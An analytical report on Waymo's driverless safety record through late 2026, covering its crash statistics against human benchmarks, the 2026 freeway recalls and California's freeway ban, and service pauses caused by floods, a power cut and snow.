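Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. It includes every crash in which another vehicle, person or object touched a moving Waymo, whoever was at fault. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires and those of human drivers from police records. It publishes its data so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

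The table gives the results by city. Waymo publishes the injury rates. The numbers of serious-injury crashes, including fatal ones, are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The expected numbers do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Area | Miles, millions | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Human benchmark | Serious-injury crashes: Waymo | Expected of human drivers |
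|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 | 10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 | 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 3 | 58 |

Overall, Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, which is 82 percent fewer, and it had 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes. These differences are too large to be luck. With the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for crash rates, three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the top of that range is about 85 percent below the human benchmark. For injury crashes, the same method gives a reduction of 79 to 85 percent if the benchmark is exactly right.

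The results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo's table shows a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, and they would have had none about 15 percent of the time. In Austin, human drivers would have had none about 3 percent of the time. Los Angeles is the only city where a count of zero is strong evidence by itself.

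The overall reduction has grown with each update. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85 percent fewer serious injuries. Waymo then reported 92 percent fewer serious-injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent after 220 million. The increase may reflect added mileage rather than better software. If the human benchmark stayed near 0.21 crashes per million miles, a constant total of three crashes would produce all three of Waymo's latest percentages. That would still be good news, because Waymo would have driven about 100 million miles without another serious crash. However, the count could rise later because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and lists a case as unknown until it obtains one.

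The benchmark involves more guesswork than the count of Waymo's crashes. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its advantage on injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a confidence interval for the correction, and the true share of unreported crashes may vary from place to place. It does not correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably understates its advantage there.

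San Francisco also has a large effect on the total, accounting for 30 percent of the miles but about 59 percent of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, because the human benchmark there is so high. The benchmark is high partly because Waymo adjusts it for where its cars drive, giving more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where the cars spend more time. This is fairer than using a citywide average, but the result depends on how well the model estimates the risk of each area.

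Waymo was less careful when it announced these results in September. It called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the estimated difference in crashes, assuming one injury per crash. The evidence for a large benefit is strong, but the figure of 841 is subject to all the uncertainties of the benchmark.

Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the areas where it drives, so this limit does not make the comparison unfair for the existing service. It matters more for expansion, because the results cannot be applied to other kinds of road.

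Freeways are the clearest case, because the 82 percent reduction cannot show that freeway service is safe. Waymo says on its crash-data page and in its January filing that the human benchmark is for surface streets, but the domain described in that filing includes freeways. If the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving, Waymo is comparing freeway miles with a surface-street benchmark, which probably works in its favor because freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile. If the total excludes freeway driving, the comparison contains no evidence about freeways.

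Waymo's crash counts also leave out some of the harm its cars could cause. If a Waymo swerves and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count unless something touches the Waymo. This rule keeps the counts consistent with police records, which do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. In June 2025, Waymo also refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes, which matter most but are the slowest to reveal a new fault (Waymo, 2025).

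### How a good average can hide a bad new condition

Suppose that human drivers have 1 crash per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 20 crashes in 100 million miles. The fleet's rate is 0.2 per million, which is 80 percent lower. Now suppose that 5 million of those miles were on freeways, where the company had recently started operating, and that 10 of the crashes happened there.

| Road | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
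|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95 million | 10 | 0.11 | 89 percent better |
| Freeways | 5 million | 10 | 2.00 | Twice as bad |
| All | 100 million | 20 | 0.20 | 80 percent better |

Freeways make up only 5 percent of the miles, so the problem there has little effect on the average. A company that looked only at its overall record would see a slight decline from 89 to 80 percent and might continue to expand. If human drivers crash less often on freeways, say 0.5 times per million miles, the fleet compares even worse there, with four times the human crash rate.

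Counting freeway miles separately reveals the problem, but only after millions of miles. After the first million, the fleet would have had about two crashes where the benchmark predicted one, which could easily be chance. After 5 million, it would have had about 10, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would still have 10 or more about 3 percent of the time. Because the crashes happen before the statistics become convincing, a company needs evidence from simulation and staged tests before it opens a new kind of road, and a low mileage limit once it has.

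Waymo's real figures could hide a failure of the same kind. If Waymo drove another 5 million miles in some new condition and had injury crashes there at twice the human rate, it would have about 38 more injury crashes, but its overall advantage would fall only from 82 to 79 percent.

The published averages combine types of crash with very different results. At intersections, Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, with 15 against a benchmark of 404. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was 48 percent, with 88 against 169. This may be partly because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The reduction at intersections dominates Waymo's average, so expanding to roads with few intersections and a lot of queuing traffic would bring less of that benefit.

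Favarò and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that overall rates can miss the risk in particular situations. Waymo's criteria therefore include pass marks for groups of scenarios as well as crash rates. They also allow Waymo to measure obedience to some traffic laws per encounter instead of per mile. This works better for stopped school buses, since a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting one. If a car stops correctly for 300 school buses in a row, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 100, however many miles it drove in between.

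### How other companies decide

Other companies rely on judgement too. For *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems, each at a different company. The participants worked in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and had 2 to 12 years' experience in the field. In interviews lasting 45 to 75 minutes, the researchers asked how each company tests, what it counts as a pass and where the difficulties lie, then grouped the answers into themes.

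The participants' companies did not all use the same criterion to decide when to move to the next stage. One participant compared results with requirements set before the test campaign. Two used measures of performance and coverage to decide whether they needed more tests. Two said they relied partly on experience when the results were unclear, and two said time and resources also affected how much they tested.

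Some companies use mileage. One participant described releasing a system in phases, each with a mileage target. Another considered whether the cars kept behaving as expected as the miles accumulated, but found it hard to say how much road data was enough. Participants had ways to generate more test scenarios and make simulations more realistic, but they reported no generally effective way to define "safe enough".

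The study had only nine participants, none based in the United States, and the researchers recruited seven of them through people they already knew. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not inspect any test records. The interviews therefore cannot show how common each practice is, but they support the narrower conclusion that companies use different criteria. Finding one firm with a fixed, universal threshold would not overturn that conclusion, because the other firms would still use different criteria.

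Song and colleagues conclude that the basic difficulty is judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and that more evidence will not resolve it. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that developers should write the safety argument while they design the system, because those who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. A robotaxi company is especially prone to this because it accumulates miles every day by carrying passengers, mostly on roads it already knows. If it writes down beforehand what would convince it that its cars can handle a closed freeway lane, it can see how few of those miles count as evidence.

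## Opening freeways to driverless cars

Waymo took almost two years to go from employee rides on freeways to public ones, although it had a strong commercial reason to hurry. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2023 race across Phoenix. A Tesla on Interstate 10 covered the 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo, which had to avoid freeways, took nearly 55.

By 2013 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had software that could drive on freeways under an employee's supervision. Ordinary freeway driving is fairly simple, because there are no four-way junctions and few pedestrians or cyclists. Driving without a supervisor is much harder, and mistakes can do more harm at freeway speeds, because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph.

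### From employees to the public

On 8 January 2024 Waymo announced driverless freeway trips for its employees in Phoenix. Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’* reported that they were due to start within weeks. In support, Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) cited years of driverless service on other roads and millions of freeway miles in cars and heavy trucks. A specialist had been aboard for all of those freeway miles, but Waymo did not report in the announcement how often specialists had taken over, or why.

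The CPUC approved freeway rides in the Bay Area in March 2024, 20 months before Waymo offered them to the public, so regulators were not the main obstacle. Waymo still required a human driver on Bay Area freeways, and that limit caused a problem in April 2024, when a driverless car on its way to a San Francisco depot could continue only by taking US 101. The car pulled over in a coned-off area, and five more Waymos and some human drivers followed it onto the closed road, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

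A more serious case occurred in October 2025, weeks before the public launch. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car obeyed its operating limit by stopping, but there was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, where stopping was dangerous. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* calls this one of the most dramatic crashes in Waymo's recent federal reports.

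Waymo began public freeway rides in three regions on 12 November 2025, using the same software and sensors as on city streets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). If a car needed to pull over, it would try to leave the freeway and stop on a nearby road.

Waymo decided when to launch freeway rides. Its post *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* based the case for launching on "millions of miles logged on freeways" with employees and guests, and on testing and preparation. The post did not include a freeway crash rate, a count of mistakes or any test results.

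Millions of freeway miles can include very few of the situations that matter most. At a briefing before the launch, Waymo software engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that critical events happen less often on freeways, so the company has fewer opportunities to see how its cars handle them (CleanTechnica, *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway*, 2025, quoting TechCrunch). If cars met a confusing lane closure once every 50,000 freeway miles, for example, a million miles would include about 20. Even if the cars handled all 20 correctly, their true failure rate at such closures could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

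Waymo used simulation and closed courses to fill this gap. Waymo (2026) explained in August that replaying recorded drives is not enough, because the recorded traffic does not react when the simulated car brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles do react. This should help with Waymo's example of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes.

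A closed lane poses a different problem because the cones do not react to anything, but the car has to recognise what they mean. Testers can set out cones on a closed course, but Waymo has not published how many layouts it tried or how often its cars passed.

Before the launch, Waymo showed reporters videos of its cars dealing with skidding vehicles, flooding and animals on the road. Kreitmann also listed construction and police activity among the hazards, and told reporters that Waymo had "made sure the Waymo driver can handle them all", according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Within a year, Waymo's cars had mishandled both construction and police activity, so the company had overestimated how well they would handle hazards it had foreseen.

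### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

The first failures listed in the recall filing happened five months after the launch. The table follows the chronology that Waymo gave NHTSA, except for the return of public rides, which comes from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | – |
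| From 20 April | Waymo reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving until it had operational fixes | Field Safety Committee |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | – |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had found and dealt with the root causes | Field Safety Committee |
| 1 June | Executives asked for more information about driving near construction | Safety Board |
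| 8 June | Waymo decided to hold a recall | Safety Board |
| 16 June | Waymo began installing new software | Not stated |
| 25 June | Waymo began to resume freeway driving | Not stated |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation had the new software | – |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides resumed, starting in Phoenix | Not stated |

Waymo's response in April included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures", which it described as an operational measure without explaining how it worked. Staff may have given the cars advance information about planned roadworks. That would keep a car off a ramp that Waymo knew to be closed, but it would not help the software recognise a closure missing from that information.

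Unlike the Phoenix cars, the Bay Area cars were already on the freeway when they entered construction zones, driving between the cones into the closed lane beside them. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. If a car steered between cones to avoid another hazard, testing with cones and hazards separately might have missed the fault, because it appeared only when both were present. The April measures seem to have addressed how the Phoenix cars entered, but not the software's poor recognition of closures.

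Waymo also expanded between these two failures. CBS News reported that it opened freeway service in Miami in May. Miami was one of its four freeway markets when it paused the service later that month. Waymo had added another city within weeks of six cars missing closure signs, relying on a remedy it had barely had time to test in service.

Waymo publicly described the May pause as one of its "proactive decisions". It said it was adding recent technical lessons to its software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News about a ride that month in which his car sped up in a construction zone despite signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

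The recall, number 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo left out cars that could not drive on freeways without a human driver, so Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) was wrong to treat this number as the size of the whole fleet.

The June software addressed the fault much more directly. It recognized freeway construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. It described these changes in a filing dated 2 July, after a vaguer version on 17 June. Neither version includes test results, so outsiders can tell that the remedy targeted the right problem but not how well it worked.

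Waymo's internal reviews worked in some respects. The Field Safety Committee met the day after the May failures and restricted driving at once, and the Safety Board asked for more evidence before ordering the recall. But Waymo itself decided when its remedy was good enough.

### Two dates for one return

Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the return of rides to late July, and Freedom Bunker gives 29 July for Phoenix. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Waymo first sent cars back onto freeways without public passengers, then admitted customers 34 days later, since it had used the same order for the original launch. Waymo did not specify in the filing who, if anyone, was in the cars in June.

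On 25 June Waymo was also four days from finishing the software update. This wasn't necessarily a risk, because Waymo could have limited freeway driving to cars that already had the new version.

### How many closures did the cars handle correctly?

Waymo has not published the number of construction zones that its cars passed safely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. The 13 cars in the recall filing entered closed freeway areas during the first 27 weeks of public freeway service. If the fleet encountered 100 closures a week, it failed at about 1 in 200, which would be alarming. At 10,000 closures a week, the rate would be about 1 in 20,000, which might compare well with that of human drivers, who also drive into closed lanes.

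Other basic figures are missing too. *Waymo's highway driving sets stage for wider robotaxi expansion* (Wessling, 2025) reported that Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles when freeway service began and was adding over 2 million a week, but the company did not give the freeway share. Waymo also did not disclose how many cars it had cleared for freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars will start driving on freeways in three US cities*, and FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reported that it was unclear how many riders had access. The recall later revealed how many cars could use freeways, but that count does not measure how much they drove on them.

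Twelve of the 13 failures occurred on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. We would expect such clustering when many cars run the same software, because if one car misreads a closure, the next car to reach it may do the same. The risk therefore depends on both each car's chance of failure and how quickly Waymo notices the first failure and redirects the other cars.

Because the failures came in clusters, a quiet period after a software update is less reassuring. If each day with failures counts once, the old software failed three times in 27 weeks. Waymo opened freeway service in Austin in September, when the new software had been on freeways for 14 weeks at most. If the update had changed nothing and Waymo drove as much each week as before, it would have expected about 1.6 days with failures in that time, with about a 21 percent chance of having none. Waymo may have had better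 evidence from staged closures or simulation, but it has not published any.

### The failures of November 2026

On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the city, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The patrol cars were holding back the traffic behind them so that workers could clear debris. Freedom Bunker reported that several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars to make it stay back. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, although Waymo had told Baron a year earlier it had worked with the force to prepare for freeway service.

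The June remedy fixed a narrower fault than the one that appeared in November, and only the construction closure clearly fell within its scope. The June software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the car on Interstate 280 detected no sign of construction, the improvement would not have applied.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving on California freeways without a person at the wheel. The order covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Unlike Cruise in 2023, Waymo kept its permits and could still carry passengers on surface streets.

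Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV acted anyway because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". The DMV said this had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

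The DMV's argument is stronger. Even if one in five such entries caused a collision, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none in three entries, so the absence of injuries is weak evidence that the next entry will be harmless. Waiting for a crash would also have meant waiting for a car to hit a worker or a parked vehicle at freeway speed. The recurrence alone was a reason to act, because it showed that the remedy had not reliably prevented the failure for which Waymo had recalled the cars.

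Waymo could also cite its overall crash record, but the human benchmark is for surface streets. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, also told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make the record hard to interpret. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, still considers automated vehicles safer than human drivers, but thinks they often fail to understand context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). His criticism fits a car that can detect a police cruiser but still tries to overtake it during a traffic break.

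Waymo also suspended driverless freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. That was sensible, since the same fault could have appeared there. Later in November, Waymo filed a new recall over its cars driving in closed freeway lanes.

The California ban and Waymo's wider pause were both in force on 20 November, and neither had an end date. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It has not announced how many closures the cars must handle correctly or what failure rate it would accept.

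Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. They can take over to protect road workers, but engineers can then only simulate what the car would have done. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, welcomed California's firmness. He pointed out that freeways are especially valuable to Waymo because they lead to airports, which gives the company a strong incentive to return quickly.

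## Weather and power cuts as limits that change by the hour

A robotaxi can leave its operational design domain without leaving its mapped area, because the weather can change during a trip. A street that was dry when the passenger got in may be flooded when the car reaches it.

The boundary can also move more than once in a day. According to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, forecasters for the week of 23 November 2026 expected San Francisco's heaviest rain on Tuesday night, when the tide would be low, and exceptionally high tides on Tuesday and Wednesday mornings. High tides can flood low-lying roads with little or no rain, so a road could flood from the tide, drain, and flood again from rain within about a day.

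An operator therefore needs limits that it can change quickly. Waymo told California regulators in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* that it may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather.

### From the forecast to the kerb

The first control is the forecast. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts along with other information, and each car also measures the weather and shares its readings with the other cars in the city. Warnings must come early enough for cars to finish their rides and return to the depot. If the ride and the drive back each take 20 minutes, Waymo needs about 40 minutes' warning to clear an area without leaving cars parked in it.

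The second control is to restrict the service or pause it. Waymo's pauses over the past year had these causes:

| Date | Area | What prompted the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | San Francisco | Cars blocking streets in a power cut |
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning |
| Late April 2026 | San Antonio | An empty car entering flood water |
| 21 May 2026 | Atlanta | Cars stuck in flood water |
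| By 22 May 2026 | Austin, Dallas and Houston | Storm forecast |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Heavy rain and cars stuck on flooded streets |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of storms and very high tides |

Four of these pauses came after cars were already in trouble, and the other three were precautions. At Christmas, Waymo paused service because of what it called the "critical severity" of the flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The Texas pause was "out of an abundance of caution", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Before the pause of 23 November, city officials had discussed the forecast with Waymo for several days, according to World Journal. They had also asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported.

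Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said pausing was the right response in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather" (quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Pausing also slows down fixing the problem, because a car in a depot collects no evidence about driving through a storm. Waymo has to get that evidence from simulation, staged tests or cars with specialists aboard.

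If the weather worsens while a car is on the road, the car itself has to detect the change and slow down, or reach a minimal risk condition if slowing down isn't enough. Waymo's cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, partly to match the traffic around them. Lower speed gives a car more time to see and brake, but it helps much less when the car is driving into deep water.

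These controls can fail in different ways. The car may not detect that it has reached a limit, in which case it needs better sensing or a wider safety margin. It may detect the limit but respond incorrectly, in which case engineers have to change the response. Or it may stop as designed and block the road. The harm then depends on where the car stops, how many others stop at the same time and how quickly someone can move them, so better sensors won't fix the problem.

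### Flood water in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless car slowed for flood water on a 40 mph road in San Antonio but kept driving. It had detected the operating limit but responded wrongly. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026).

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The report to NHTSA describes the defect as a tendency to slow without stopping on faster roads.

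That was a sensible first step because Waymo could take it within hours. But it left the car's response to water unchanged, so it depended on Waymo knowing where the water would be.

A month later, Waymo did not know that roads in Atlanta were flooding. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush on 20 May, according to AJC, the city's main newspaper. Roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. An empty Waymo drove into the water and stayed there for about an hour, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026). The company stopped its Atlanta service for about a week.

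Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for AJC (2026), was in another Waymo that afternoon. It got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. First the car tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water while other cars got through in the shallower one. A customer service agent had to reverse it out twice.

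The car park incident shows that a minimal risk manoeuvre can take a car into danger. In the second incident, the car seems to have failed to detect the water, and Knudsen thought so too. But she also told a television station that the car did not slow down as much as she expected, which suggests it may have slowed a little. Without the car's data, outsiders cannot tell whether it failed to detect the water or underestimated the depth.

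The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood that a weather forecast would not help it avoid, such as one from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer.

A lasting remedy has to improve how the car responds to floodwater. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it had not supplied one and must file an amended report. Waymo later filed a final remedy for its freeway recall, but apparently not for the flood recall. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentioned only the weather restrictions and Waymo's statement that it was working on more software safeguards.

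By then, Waymo's cars had caused a different problem in San Francisco, during a storm on 18 November. The company had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. One Waymo still blocked traffic at a flooded junction beside the Panhandle, a park, and another stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 am and resumed it the next morning.

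Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. Waymo has not explained whether they drove in and stalled, which would repeat the San Antonio mistake, or stopped at the water's edge, which would avoid it but may still block a junction. If engineers make cars stop for water more readily, they should expect more blocked streets unless the cars can also turn round or wait somewhere else.

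### The San Francisco power cut

Hundreds of cars can stop at the same time for the same reason, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across a wide area.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm its choice. The worker advises the car on the safest action but does not steer it, and the car then normally proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars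 waited in the road for an answer.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose a team can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receives 400, so most cars get an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises requests to 900 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 10 minutes. The growth eventually slows because waiting cars don't reach more dark signals, but by then they are holding up other traffic.

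Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although ordinary traffic jams may have caused some. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported over 1,500 robotaxis, but probably meant stops. Waymo had at least 800 cars in the area, according to Landymore's *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again*, and one car can stop several times.

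People had to retrieve Waymos by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency crews moved at least two of the cars. One Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers spent almost three hours on 31 calls to Waymo. The company eventually had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in batches.

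The cars had detected the dark signals, and requesting help is a reasonable precaution for one car at one junction. Waymo said this approach dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts, and that it was now adapting the approach to "our current scale". The fleet had outgrown the safeguard even though every car was still within its California operating domain, which lists roads, speeds, weather and hours but not how many cars may need help at once.

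Crash statistics would not have revealed this limit, because the rule of three assumes that failures happen independently, and here one fire affected cars all over the city. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transport agency, suggested asking what number of automated vehicles is reasonable "by time of day, by geography and weather". That would make fleet size an operating limit, which seems right for a service that relies on a shared pool of remote workers.

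Waymo responded with software that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had also given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. The software should reduce requests, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution.

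At the hearing, Waymo would not disclose how many cars each remote worker supports, how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would add capacity. Without those figures, the city cannot work out how large a power cut the service could now handle. Philip Koopman argued in a report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and overload the phone network at the same time, so software written for power cuts would address only part of the problem.

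### Snow

Waymo's California domain excludes widespread snow and ice that have built up on the road, so a few flakes melting on wet tarmac would not trigger the exclusion.

Snow reduces grip, and the effect on braking is large. On a level road, a car travelling at speed v needs a braking distance of roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. Typical values of μ are about 0.7 on dry tarmac, 0.2 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice. From 25 mph, a car therefore needs about 30 feet to stop on a dry road, 104 on packed snow and 209 on ice. To stop within 30 feet on packed snow, it would have to slow to about 13 mph. If the surface turned out to be ice, it would need 60 feet even at that speed. Slowing down protects the car only if it has judged the surface correctly.

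Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) explains how the company is preparing its cars for bad weather. Its sixth-generation system combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Heating elements and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Test teams have driven in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. They also make cars lose traction on closed courses and simulate rare storms.

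By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. Those miles are useful for training the software but are far too few to show that the cars crash less often than human drivers. They are also spread across very different conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout.

In one respect, snow suits a step-by-step approach better than freeways do, because an operator could start with a light dusting, then allow slush, then packed snow. But a storm can take a car through all of these in one trip, so a car cleared only for light snow still needs a safe way to get off the road in heavy snow. Ploughs make this harder by piling snow along the kerb where the car would normally stop.

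Waymo opened to the public in Denver on 1 September 2026, according to *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (Blyn, 2026). Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets less than five. Waymo had begun testing in Denver a year before it opened, so it had a winter to collect data. But by late August, employees had been riding in its new Ojai cars for only a little over a month, according to *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026). Those summer rides could not have tested the cars on snow.

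When Waymo launched driverless rides in Denver, it did not say whether the cars would carry passengers in snow. It has said that its cars come to a safe stop when conditions worsen, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Stopping works for a shower, but snow can stay on the road for days.

On 23 November the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing in snow and winter conditions. The company has not announced rider-only service on snow-covered roads, and there is no public sign that it has begun. Tesla's unsupervised cars operate in Texas and Florida, where snow is rare, so they provide little evidence about driverless service in snow. It is less clear whether a smaller operator elsewhere already carries passengers on snow without a driver.

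Waymo also planned to expand to Detroit, starting with people driving the cars, according to Gizmodo's *Is Waymo Ready for the Icy Streets of Detroit and Denver?*, and it has tested in nearby Novi and in Buffalo, New York.

Who decides when to start carrying passengers in snow will vary by place. In California, the domain that the DMV approved excludes snow, so Waymo would presumably need the department's agreement to change it. In the European Union, where Waymo hopes to start service in Munich in late 2027, regulators approve the weather limits together with the vehicle, and the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre on reaching them. In Colorado, Waymo certified its own technology as safe by ticking a box, and Denver has no power to regulate its cars, city officials said in Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Waymo had 60 cars there in November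 and planned to expand before the end of the year, during its first winter of public service.

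## When one step outward is evidence for the next

A clean flight at 300 knots is fairly good evidence about 310 knots, but a clean summer in Denver is poor evidence about driving there in snow. Six conditions explain most of the difference:

- The steps lie in order on a scale, so the team knows which direction is harder.
- A precursor, a measurable change that comes before the failure, appears at least one step early.
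- The team writes down a prediction before the step, so it can recognise a surprise.
- The system stays the same, or the team retests it after a change.
- Exposure at the new point is small, in miles, flights or people.
- A working retreat exists if the step goes badly.

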